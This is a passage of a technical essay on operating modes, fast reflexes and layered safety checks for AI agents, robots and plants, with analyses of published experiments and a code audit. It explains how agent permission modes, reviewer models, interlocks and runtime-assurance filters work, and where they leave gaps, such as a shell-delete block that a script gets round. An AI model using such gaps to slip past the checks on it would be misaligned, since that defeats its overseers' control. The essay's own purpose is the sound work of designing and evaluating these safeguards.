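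A minimum dwell time of two steps makes the example stable. More generally, control theorists have proved that a linear system stays stable under switching if every mode is stable by itself and the minimum dwell time is long enough. Switching at any time is safe if the same measure of the error shrinks at every step in every mode, but the example has no such measure.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model supervises a fast controller, for example on a robot or a power grid. Every few seconds or minutes, the language model may change the controller's targets, limits or mode, and its choice stays in force until the next successful call. The model's response time therefore acts as a minimum dwell time, but nothing ensures that this is long enough for stability. Because of this delay, the model also chooses modes using out-of-date measurements.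 Du and Chan describe stability across such switches as "largely unanalyzed". The problem is probably harder for a coding agent, because nobody has an equation for how a software project responds to a change of mode.

### Learning when to start and stop

In all these examples, a person writes the modes and the switching rules. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduces options, a reinforcement learning counterpart to modes. An option is a course of action that can last for many steps. It has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each situation. A "diagnose" option could start after any failed call, follow a policy for reading logs and running tests, and stop once it found the cause. If it also had a 10% chance of stopping at each step before then, a fruitless search would last ten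 steps on average.

The agent learns the value of an option much as it learns the value of a single action. If an option brings no reward for k steps and then leads to a situation with value V, the option's value is γ^k V, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a four-step diagnosis that leads to a situation with value 0.8 is worth about 0.52, which is more than another retry worth 0.3.

The agent may also do better by stopping an option early. After two steps, finishing the diagnosis is worth about 0.65. If the agent has already seen enough to start a repair worth 0.7, it should switch. Sutton and colleagues proved that, if the values are accurate, interrupting an option whenever another is worth more never lowers expected reward.

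Learned values are noisy, though, so an agent can flicker between two options of similar value, just as it can around a single threshold. In later work, Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup trained both the policies and the stopping conditions, and found that options tended to shrink towards single steps. To counter this, they added a small penalty for switching, so that a rival option has to be better by some margin. MicroPsi's selection threshold works the same way, but a designer wrote it by hand.

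### Five designs in use

Designers use modes for very different purposes. A spacecraft's safe mode protects it after a fault. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has modes that set how much it can do without asking. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) uses modes to decide when an agent should rethink its approach. In *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado, 2026), modes are meant to stop simulated historical characters from giving in too easily. In *Drive-Based Behavior Modeling for Emotionally Responsive NPCs* (Bicalho, Baffa and Feijó, 2025), they are meant to make game characters believable.

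| Design | What triggers a switch | What the mode changes | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft safe mode | Fault-detection software | Shuts down non-essential equipment and keeps power and communication going | A command from engineers |
| Claude Code | Usually the user | Which actions need approval | The user, for example by approving a plan |
| ReflexGrad | Five low progress scores in a row | How the agent revises its own instructions | A cooldown of five steps |
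| Historical simulation | Pressure from the other character | The instruction for the next reply | A new reading on the next turn |
| Game characters | Levels of three simulated brain chemicals | The next activity, such as fleeing or resting | A new reading on the next cycle |

Safe mode is the most cautious of these designs because the software can start it but people have to end it. In July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, the New Horizons probe overloaded its main computer by compressing old data while storing commands for the flyby. The probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. A radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so waiting for instructions would have been dangerous. Engineers found the cause and resumed observations three days later.

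In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests. The acceptEdits mode lets it edit files and run common file commands in the working directory without asking. In plan mode, it can read and explore, but it normally can't edit the source until the user approves its plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The bypassPermissions mode removes nearly all checks.

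Users mostly switch these modes with a key press, so problems are more likely to come from a user losing track of the current mode than from noise around a threshold. In Claude Code, for example, Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but pressing it when a plan is awaiting approval approves the plan, and the agent starts editing.

### Does switching improve results?

The best measurements come from ReflexGrad, which Kadu and Krishnan tested on ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks such as heating a tomato and putting it in a cabinet. A language model scores each step from 0 to 10 for progress. In fast mode, the agent revises its written instructions every three steps. If five scores in a row are below 4, it enters slow mode, in which a language model works out what went wrong and writes a short plan. Neither mode changes the instructions during the cooldown that follows, so the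 agent can try the plan before low scores from its old approach lead to more revisions.

The agent enters slow mode only when all five scores are low. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9 would not trigger it, even though their average is low (3.4).

| Version | Success with GPT-5 | Success with Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither process | 46.3% | 35.1% |
| Slow process only | 53.0% | 42.5% |
| Fast process only | 69.4% | 61.2% |
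| Both, with switching | 88.1% | 75.4% |

These are averages over ten runs of 134 tasks. With GPT-5, the two processes together added 41.8 percentage points, more than the 29.8 points they added separately. This is good evidence that the processes complement each other, but it doesn't show that the agent needs this particular switching rule, because each ablation removed a whole process. Running the slow process on a fixed schedule would be a fairer test of the rule.

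The exact settings don't seem to matter much. Kadu and Krishnan tried requiring three or seven low scores instead of five, and a cut-off of 3 or 7 instead of 4, and GPT-5's success rate never fell below 84.3%. They kept the cooldown at five steps in these tests, so it remains unknown whether this minimum dwell time helps. A wrong plan could do a lot of harm, because episodes in the main tests lasted at most 15 steps and an agent that enters slow mode at step 5 can't do so again until step 11.

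In one run with Qwen, the agent failed 33 tasks, and in 21 of them it lacked some basic knowledge. For example, it recognised in slow mode that the food wasn't heating but didn't know to use the microwave. Switching modes at the right time can't help if the agent is no better at the task in the new mode.

In four other failures, the scoring model gave high scores to irrelevant actions. It did this in about 3% of its calls. If these errors are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one of five bad steps gets a high score and delays the switch. Kadu and Krishnan use the same 3% to estimate how often the agent would enter slow mode unnecessarily, but a score that is too high can only prevent a switch.

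ReflexGrad also did better than three methods that search or revise more extensively, although Kadu and Krishnan had to reimplement those methods for ALFWorld. With Qwen, it did worse than ReflAct, which reached 80.6% with one worked example. ReflAct made about 10 model calls per task, while ReflexGrad made about 100. For a familiar kind of task, giving the agent an example may work better than adding modes.

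### Modes that trap an agent, and modes it can't reach

In the historical simulation, a blacksmith and a young warrior negotiate over a repaired sword. Each character speaks three times. A language model rates the pressure and new information in each message, and ordinary code calculates

r = D × (1 − 0.3u) × max(0.5, 1 − 0.12t)

Here D is the pressure, weighted by how committed the character is to its original plan, u is the doubt raised by new information, and t is how long the character has been in its current mode. The most resistant mode, called reinforcement, requires r above 0.65. Opposition requires more than 0.50 and negotiation more than 0.25. Below that, the character goes along with the other character.

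The last factor, habituation, works against a minimum dwell time. The longer a character stays in a mode, the lower r becomes, which should stop it from being stubborn forever. But suppose D stays at 0.7 with no doubt, and t counts the turns already spent in the current mode, restarting after each switch. The character spends one turn in reinforcement, three in opposition and one in negotiation, then returns to opposition because its habituation has worn off. It would keep alternating between opposition and negotiation even though nothing in the conversation had changed, and three turns per character are too few to reveal this.

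Habituation is also too slow to help in such a short conversation. By a character's third turn the factor has fallen only to 0.76, so a character with no doubt and D above about 0.86 stays in reinforcement throughout. The smallest models tended to get stuck in reinforcement, spending 53% to 80% of turns there. One heavily compressed model went along with the other character on 86.7% of turns, while two larger models negotiated on 67%. All the models used the same thresholds, so the differences may partly reflect how each one rated pressure.

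Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado ran 42 sessions, half with the engine and half without it. With the engine, 12 of 21 negotiations ended with a commitment to do something later, such as help repair the blacksmith's roof, while none did without it. The sessions without the engine lacked the rating step, the characters' inner voices and the strategic planning as well as the modes, so the comparison can't show what the modes contributed. They also ran each combination of model, scenario and condition only once.

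The game characters fail in a different way, and also show why modes are easier to check than continuous variables. Hunger, tiredness and danger change a character's simulated dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline. A table of thresholds converts these levels into an emotion, and the state machine chooses an activity from the emotion, its intensity and the current activity. "Disgust", which leads to avoidance, requires dopamine and serotonin below 0.3, but every such combination also meets the conditions for sadness, surprise or fear, depending on noradrenaline. If the program checks those emotions first, a character can never be disgusted. This would explain why Bicalho and colleagues recorded no avoidance.

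Anyone can find this fault by reading the table, without running the program. The researchers found another by counting how often each activity occurred. Surprise was assigned to exploring, and characters explored in 30.6% of recorded cases because any noradrenaline level between 0.5 and 0.7 counted as surprise. Of 100 characters, 62 survived all 100 cycles, but the researchers did not compare them with characters run by a state machine that responded directly to hunger and danger. The simulated chemicals may therefore have added nothing to the characters' survival.

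A mode can also hide differences that matter. In the historical simulation, readings of 0.26 and 0.50 both produce an instruction to negotiate, whereas 0.51 produces opposition. With a continuous variable, 0.50 and 0.51 would have almost the same effect. Bicalho and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating how intense an emotion is as well as which emotion it is, so that an angry character attacks only when the intensity is above 0.7.

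None of these experiments compared modes with a continuous variable that controlled the same behaviour, so the choice has to be based mainly on the task. Modes make sense for permissions and for procedures that an agent should either follow fully or not start. They also help when someone needs to test every case, as with six permission modes and the 30 possible switches between them. A continuous variable is usually better for settings such as message length or the randomness of choices, where a slightly larger problem calls for a slightly larger response. Many agents need both. Every mode should have an exit that the agent can reach, such as a time limit or a request for help.

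### Who should be able to force or block a switch?

A sensible default is to let many people and components make an agent more cautious, but let only an authorised person give it more freedom. If an agent could leave "diagnose" mode by declaring itself calm, the mode would provide little protection. The restriction also has to be in code outside the policy, so that text in the transcript can't change it.

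Claude Code largely follows this pattern. Anthropic explains that a deny rule, which blocks a particular tool or action, applies in every mode because the harness checks it before the mode. Administrators can turn off auto mode for a whole organisation, and sessions already in auto mode leave it when they receive the new setting. A settings file inside a project can start a session in plan mode but not in auto or bypassPermissions. This partly protects users who download a stranger's code, though the file can still select acceptEdits.

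The company that makes an agent also has a large influence by choosing the starting mode, which many users never change. Developers originally had to enable auto mode with a command-line option, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In current versions, most interactive sessions start in auto mode, though Anthropic cautions that it doesn't guarantee safety.

Letting anything force a cautious mode has risks. An attacker who can make a coding agent's calls fail could keep it in "diagnose" mode and stop it from working. Halting can also do damage, for example if the agent is halfway through changing a database. Designers therefore need to specify how the agent finishes or undoes its current action before it changes modes.

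People should sometimes block a safe mode in advance. New Horizons had only one chance to observe Pluto up close, and a probe waiting in safe mode would have missed it. For the days around the flyby, engineers put it in an "encounter mode", in which it would handle a fault and resume observing instead of stopping to wait for instructions.

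## What do fast reflexes add to a slower policy?

An operating mode can restrict an agent for hours, but some events need a response within a second. Designers use "reflex" for two kinds of response. A speed reflex acts because the policy is too slow, much like a spinal reflex. A safety reflex stops or replaces an action the policy has already chosen, like the module that halted Brooks's robot Allen when something was directly ahead.

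These purposes call for opposite rules for arbitrating control between the reflex and the policy. A speed reflex should act by default, and the policy should be able to correct it after deliberating. With a safety reflex, the policy acts by default and the reflex can overrule it. The policy must not be able to overrule a safety reflex, just as it must not be able to release itself from a cautious mode.

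### Acting while a language model deliberates

Most simulators pause the world while a language model decides what to do. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) keeps it running. At 30 frames per second, the environment advances by 30t frames, rounded up, during a decision that takes t seconds. GPT-5 took 4 seconds per decision on average, or 120 frames. Fire and flood episodes lasted at most 1,500 frames, so an average decision used up at least 8% of an episode.

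The agents had to rescue objects from fire, flood or wind in a simulator called HAZARD. Each object was worth 5 points or 1, damage halved its value, and destruction reduced it to zero. The score, called the value rate, is the share of the total value that the agent saved. On the fire tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.73 when the world paused while it decided and 0.35 when the world kept running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 13 seconds per decision, fell from 0.77 to 0.10. A rule-based agent that went for nearby objects barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.35, because it decided almost instantly.

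The Rapid-Reflex Async-Reflect Agent combines the two approaches. A fast controller picks an action, and the robot starts it immediately. Meanwhile a language model, the reflector, checks the action against the latest observations. If the reflector judges the action inappropriate, it supplies a replacement and the robot switches to that.

Zheng and colleagues tried two fast controllers. One was the rule-based agent. The other followed a list of targets that a language model had written in advance, and requested a new list only when a staleness score was high enough. The score combined the time elapsed, the robot's movement, and changes in the objects and the hazard. The table gives averages over the three hazards, with 25 test scenes for each.

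| Agent | Delay before acting (seconds) | Value rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 | 0.25 |
| Rules with reflector | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Prepared list alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Prepared list with reflector | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The reflector nearly doubled the rule-based controller's score but added only 0.04 to the prepared list's, a difference that could easily be chance with so few scenes. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from planning several steps at once and reusing the plan. In one fire scene, GPT-5 kept changing its target and wasted time, while the agent with a prepared list saved 8.5 of the 13 available points. That agent walked past some nearby objects, and the reflector corrected this by having the robot pick one up before crossing the room.

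The main comparison, 0.44 against 0.25 for the best ordinary language-model agent, overstates the benefit of the architecture. Zheng and colleagues had fine-tuned the reflector, a version of GPT-3.5, on 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5. The same kind of fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.25 to 0.35 without any reflex. The test also put slow agents at a disadvantage by making them stand still while deliberating, whereas a real robot could often continue its previous action.

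### Skipping the large model when a decision looks easy

Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, use a fast component to save computation. Jev is a model that can't write text. It picks one option from a list, such as which tool to call, and attaches a confidence c between 0 and 1. The harness then applies one rule:

- If c is at least τ and the harness can execute the choice, it does so.
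- Otherwise, it calls a large language model.

On 100 simulated tool-use tasks with τ = 0.5, REFLEX succeeded on 95% and called the large model 1.12 times per task. An agent that always used the large model succeeded on 88% and called it 4.10 times per task, so REFLEX made 72.7% fewer calls. The higher success rate is less certain than the reduction in calls. When Wu and Lim reran the large model alone under the same conditions, it succeeded on 91%. With two other large models as the fallback, REFLEX reduced calls by about as much, but success stayed at 86% in one case and fell from 100% to 98% in the other.

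Under this rule, nothing reviews a mistake that Jev makes with high confidence, whereas the reflector in the hazard tasks can review an action already under way. The confidence scores must therefore reliably separate easy decisions from hard ones. They did so on the 100 tasks, where 250 of the 251 decisions that Jev made on its own were valid and the exception did no harm.

The advantage shrank on other tests. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, Jev chose the right function 98.4% of the time but was only 52% accurate at deciding whether to call any function at all. Its mean confidence in the wrong calls was 0.78, so raising τ to 0.7 would still let many of them through.

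Accuracy also depended on the available options. In a controlled test, increasing the number of options from 10 to 50 lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, and adding two options that were each one fact away from being correct lowered it by 5.6 points. Most errors concerned whether the agent had enough information or authority to act. Jev wrongly committed to an irreversible action in 10% of decisions when the tempting alternative was such an action. That rate fell to 1.7% when the alternative was a request for more information, but Jev wrongly held back more often. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so it would be a poor measure of the risk of wrongly taking an irreversible action.

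A cheaper design was at least competitive with REFLEX on τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers. REFLEX cost $0.057 per conversation and succeeded on 85% of tasks. A small language model that called a larger one when needed cost $0.041 and succeeded on 92%, although the difference in success could be chance with only 60 tasks. Wu and Lim found no errors in tool choice in any of these conversations, so a specialised decision model had no such errors to correct.

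### Handing control to a simpler controller

Engineers have used safety reflexes in physical systems for decades. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified controller stands by. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a third part, the decision module, which hands control to the simple controller if the system could leave its safe region before the next check. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule in a form equivalent to this:

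u = u_policy if the predicted next state is in S

u = u_backup otherwise

Here u is the command that the system receives, and S is the set of safe states. A state belongs to S only if the available commands can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside S because no available command can prevent the crash.

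Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at v = 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by b = 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/2b = 40 metres to stop. The decision module checks every half second, and the policy always commands a constant speed. At 55 metres from the wall, the car would be at 45 metres by the next check, which leaves enough room to stop, so the module allows the policy's command. At 45 metres, it would be at 35 metres by the next check, too close to stop in time, so the module brakes at full strength and the car stops 5 metres short of the wall.

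A control barrier function gives a more gradual response. It measures the remaining safety margin, which in this example is

h = d − v²/2b

where d is the distance to the wall. The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If a is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes a ≤ b(αh/v − 1). The filter changes the policy's command only when the command breaks this limit, and then by as little as possible. The table uses α = 1 per second. Each row is a separate case in which the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the policy commands zero acceleration.

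| Distance to wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Acceleration under Simplex | Acceleration under the barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 15 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 45 | 5 | −5 | −3.75 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The barrier function intervenes earlier but more gently. Hobbs and colleagues describe such filters as smooth and minimally invasive. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out two drawbacks in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out equipment, and for many systems finding the smallest correction takes too much computation.

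Simplex can also switch back and forth. After two seconds of full braking from 45 metres, the car is doing 10 metres per second with 15 metres left. It needs 10 metres to stop, so under the rule the policy would get control back for half a second and then lose it again. Hysteresis prevents this by requiring a larger margin before the policy regains control.

Both methods are only as reliable as the models they use. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car that starts braking 45 metres from the wall hits it at about 23 kilometres per hour. A designer could always assume 4, but then the decision module would take over from the policy 10 metres earlier even on a dry road. Jäger and colleagues reduce such unnecessarily early takeovers by calculating the safe region from current conditions and choosing among several verified controllers.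 On a wheeled robot, their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so it could protect a learned controller without slowing it down.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs, and proves that the result is still safe. The paper's neural networks prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s even though some of the networks' commands were unsafe.

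Real F-16s have a related system that protects against the pilot's errors. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed turn in May 2016. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. It acted almost at the last moment, and acting that late keeps such a system from interfering with normal flying.

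A coding agent usually has no equivalent of a stopping distance, because nobody can predict exactly what a shell command will do. It also has no obvious backup controller, because halting can also do damage. The closest substitute is a tested way to undo the action, such as a snapshot. A decision module could then allow a risky command only if a recent snapshot exists.

### Shields for agents that are still learning

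Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, so they can do damage before they learn what to avoid. Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced, restricts their choices during training. The designer specifies the dangerous states and a model of how actions change the state. A program marks the dangerous states, then marks every state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

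Suppose a robot on ice always slides one cell further than it intended, and there is lava in cell 5 of a corridor. When the robot is in cell 3, the shield forbids a step to the right, because the robot would aim for cell 4, which is safe, but slide into the lava.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. If the shield replaces forbidden actions without penalizing the agent, the agent may never learn to avoid them, and the shield has to stay in place after training.

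Language-model agents rarely meet the main requirement for shielding. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that shields depend on knowing how actions affect safety, which these agents' environments don't provide. A designer can still shield a small, well-understood part of the environment, such as the steps for issuing a refund.

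### Interlocks beneath an agent in a chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) put language-model agents in charge of responding to faults in a simulated plant that makes acetone. Ordinary controllers regulate temperatures, pressures and liquid levels. The agent can adjust their targets, change the feed rate or start a spare pump. Below the agent, eleven interlocks override any command when a measurement crosses a limit, and the agent cannot change these limits. One interlock turns off the reactor's heating at 348 kelvin and can't reset until the temperature is below 345. Another opens the vents when the pressure reaches 4.00 bar, and a third also restricts the feed and stops the plant at 4.35 bar.

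Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. A stop avoids a worse outcome but costs $20,000 in the study's accounts. With an agent running on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, the number of stops fell to between 5 and 8 in the second of two test protocols. The interlocks limited how far conditions could deteriorate, and the agent helped keep the plant from reaching that limit.

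The interlocks could not ensure that the agent made good decisions. In one scenario under the first protocol, a drum was leaking and the agent lowered the target for its liquid level, which drained the drum faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 without an agent. An interlock also can't repair equipment. If a fault limits a vent valve to 20% of its range, a command to open it fully releases no more gas than the 20% opening allows.

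Vyas and Mercangöz also tested ways of checking the agent's proposals before they reached the plant. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, there were 7 stops under fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, 13 without the rules, and 15 when a second call to the same model judged the proposals instead. The rules also required the agent to fill in a structured record, which may have helped it choose better actions. For the three larger models in that protocol, no method of checking made a consistent difference. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

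The simulator paused while the agent deliberated, so the test left out the problem that Zheng and colleagues set out to measure. When the reflux pump failed, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later. Mistral 7B averaged about 6.8 minutes per decision when each proposal was first checked in simulation, so a real plant would probably have stopped before the agent acted. A speed reflex that started the spare pump immediately would suit this fault better.

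### Why one layer of checks may not be enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs at least three layers of checks because the information for these checks arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it. Before the robot moves, one layer can check the plan against the request and the rules, such as not disturbing people who are resting. Another layer can detect that a medical procedure has closed one of the rooms, but only after the robot has observed its surroundings. A further layer has to check the robot's motion continuously because a resident may step into the corridor at any time.

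The argument makes a convincing case for checking at three different times, but the claim that three separate layers are *necessary* depends more on definitions. The proof requires one check before execution, another after observation and a third during movement, and a single component that does all three still counts as three layers with hidden boundaries. Bensalem and colleagues reply that outsiders can't certify hidden layers separately, which is a good practical reason to keep the layers apart. A coding agent that never moves anything physical may not need the third layer in this form.

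They also calculate how the layers combine. The robot is safe only if it passes all three kinds of requirement, so the layers don't act as spares for one another. If they succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, the overall probability of safety is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

Earlier checks might remove plans that would cause trouble later. If this raises the last two figures to 94% and 96%, the probability is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86. In this illustrative example, three fairly good layers together still fail about one time in seven. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could be perfectly safe by blocking everything.

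### What a 1% false alarm rate does

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces many interruptions. Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions in a week and 10 of them are harmful. If a safety reflex stops 9 of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 109 alarms, of which about 8% are real.

False alarms disrupt long tasks most. If each harmless action has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a task with 50 such actions has a 39% chance of at least one, and a task with 200 has an 87% chance. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A reflex that reacts to the word "delete" could stop every task that removes temporary files and no others, so an overall rate of 1% could make the agent useless for that kind of work.

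Such a reflex can still be worth having. If each false alarm takes up a minute, the week's false alarms add up to 100 minutes. The reflex saves time overall if a harmful action takes more than about 11 minutes to fix on average, as deleting a customer database certainly would. If every false alarm shut the agent down for an hour, the break-even point would be about 11 hours. Designers should therefore give a reflex with many false alarms a mild response, such as a short pause or a second check, and keep drastic responses for triggers that are rarely wrong.

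Asking a person to confirm each alarm is a common compromise, but someone who sees 11 false alarms for every real one may start to approve them without looking. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones a week. Requiring two independent triggers to agree could lower the rate much further, but if each catches 90% of harmful actions, both will flag only 81% of them.

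### Dangers that nobody listed

Fixed triggers can miss new dangers. The coding agent's reflex is triggered only by identical calls, so a call that differs by one character gets past it. A rule that blocks the shell's delete command doesn't stop a short Python script from deleting the same files.

Engineers generally reply that a reflex is only supposed to limit the specific harms it was designed for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states explicitly that the original Simplex design protects against faults in the complex controller, and only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly, so the guarantee doesn't cover a crash of the computer that runs all three. This reply is fair as long as nobody presents the reflex as general protection.

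A reflex can cover more unforeseen causes if its trigger is a result rather than an action. The plant's pressure interlock responds to high pressure whether the cause is a blocked vent, a faulty sensor in the ordinary control system or a bad decision by the agent. For a coding agent, a file-system limit on how many files it can delete per hour would stop both the shell command and the Python script.

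Even a trigger based on results misses whatever it doesn't measure. None of the plant's eleven interlocks monitors the acetone's purity, so an agent could produce hours of unsaleable product without setting one off. A language model that reviews the agent's actions might notice such a problem, but the extra stops with Llama 3.2 3B show that a reviewer can also make things worse. As with modes, the reviewer should be able to make the agent more cautious but not switch off a fixed reflex.

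## Does a module named after a brain mechanism do any work?

Each interlock in the simulated chemical plant acts on something physical, such as a heater or a vent. An engineer can push a measurement past its limit and see what moves. A software module called "dopamine system" can run at every step and move nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, looked for such modules in an open repository that surrounds a locally run language model with 25 components, most of them named after mechanisms from cognitive science. (They are four researchers at the Shenyang Institute of Technology, not the Chen and colleagues who studied loops in coding agents.)

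### Four questions for each module

The audit asked the same four questions about every module:

1. What does it compute?
2. What kind of computation is that: a real algorithm, a table of rules, a rule of thumb under a grander name, an unfinished stub, or a name whose definition the code doesn't meet?
3. Does the resulting value reach an output?
4. What side effects does the module have?

A value passes the third question only if it changes which code runs next or what the system returns. The coding agent's strain would pass if it could switch the agent to "diagnose" mode, but not if the harness only wrote it to a log.

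Four language-model sessions with read-only access searched the code, traced which functions call which, and recorded line numbers as evidence. In 18 of the 25 modules, the value never reached anything the system produces in normal use. None of the other seven affected the order in which the program's instructions run. Four of them added only decorative text or data that nothing reads. The "seven emotions" module put a label in front of some text, and its input was always the same constant reporting success. Two others discarded a real result or reported success for actions that never took place. The last ran 15 stages and then called a language model, but left its seven intermediate results out of the call.

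### A modulator with nothing to modulate

The module most like the state layers in earlier sections is neuro_modulation. It computes a weighted sum using hand-set weights and normalises the result, but no part of the production system takes that result as an input. Its signal therefore reaches none of the five places where a state layer's signal can enter, from the learning update to a gate, and changing its weights would not change the system's replies. This conclusion comes from reading the code, because Chen and colleagues did not run an experiment on this module.

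Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier audit by two of them, *Attention weights that never reach the output*, which tested a neurotransmitter-style attention modulator. One faulty array operation removed all the modulator's influence, although the code still loaded and ran without errors. This could happen if, for example, a modulator should multiply three signals by weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the code adds up the weights first. Every signal would then be multiplied by 1, whatever the modulator computed.

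A function can also receive a modulatory value and ignore it. The hemisphere coordination module is supposed to balance two styles of processing, but when Chen and colleagues gave its balance function five different modulator values, it returned 0.5 every time. The method for broadcasting the result contained only Python's instruction to do nothing. Both functions would pass a test that checks only whether they run.

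The thalamic filter has a fault that matters more for safety. Signals that the program labels as emergencies should trigger a check against the system's rules, but none did in the tests. The global workspace module is named after a theory in which mental contents compete and the winner becomes available to the rest of the mind. Chen and colleagues gave the module 200 different contents and got a "consciousness score" of 0.3867 each time, because the scoring function never reads the content.

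No output depends on the holographic memory module's value, but the module resets the program's shared random number generator every time it stores something. In one test, this changed another component's output from 0.3238 to 0.5356. Removing a module that appears idle can therefore change an agent's behaviour, and someone running a careless ablation would mistake the effect of the reset for an effect of the memory.

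### Why the dopamine learner diverged

The dopamine module does compute a TD error, but it applies the error to the wrong situation. In the standard update, the agent moves from situation s to s′ and corrects the value of s, the one it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + αe[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate and e is a trace that gives recently visited situations more of the credit. The module corrected the value of s′ instead:

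V(s′) ← V(s′) + αe[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Collecting the terms that contain V(s′) gives

V(s′) ← (1 + αeγ)V(s′) + αe[r − V(s)]

With the module's settings, 1 + αeγ is about 1.40. The table compares three updates under this coefficient with three under a coefficient of 0.60. In both cases, the reward r and the value V(s) are set to 0, and V(s′) starts at 1.

| Update | Coefficient 1.40 | Coefficient 0.60 |
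|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 0.22 |

No reward has arrived, so the value should fall towards 0. With a coefficient of 1.40, the module instead increases its own prediction by 40% at every update, so the value would be about 17 billion after 70 updates. In the standard update, the old value's coefficient is 1 − αe, which is below 1 at any sensible learning rate, so old errors fade.

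In a full run V(s) isn't zero, and subtracting it can offset the growth while the two situations have similar values. But differences between situations still grow, and in a task with five situations the largest value reached 2.9 × 10¹³¹.

After Chen and colleagues corrected which situation gets the credit, the values converged, though the learner still did worse than a textbook version. The correction also exposed a second fault: in production, the "situation" is just a label for the result of the last action, which doesn't help predict the next reward. Every situation therefore ends up with the same value, the average reward divided by 1 − γ. If the average reward is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, that value is 5, and the TD error is r + 4.5 − 5, or r − 0.5. The TD error shows whether a reward was better or worse than average, but the module could never learn to respond, as the monkeys' dopamine neurons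 did, to a cue that predicts the reward. The production code that calls the module also discards the reward value, so even a perfect learner would have no effect.

### Five failure classes and two repairs

Chen and colleagues sort the failures by where the fault lies:

| Failure class | What is wrong | Example | Prospect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline defect | A connection fault cuts off a real algorithm | Nine-state controller, planner | Good: both repairs worked |
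| Algorithm defect | The calculation is mathematically wrong | Dopamine learner | Moderate: one partial repair |
| Definitional absence | The operation that defines the concept is missing | Causal reasoning, active inference | Needs a new implementation |
| Silent side effect | The module corrupts something unrelated | Holographic memory | Contained: give it its own random generator |
| Unreachable, dead-wired or constant-fed | The computation never runs on real inputs | Hemisphere coordination, thalamic filter | Mixed |

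Definitional absence is the hardest to repair because there is no mechanism to reconnect. Active inference is a theory in which an agent acts to minimise free energy, which is roughly how unexpected its observations are. In the module named after this theory, free energy did not change over 200 cycles. The causal reasoning module identified the direction of cause and effect correctly half the time, which is no better than chance.

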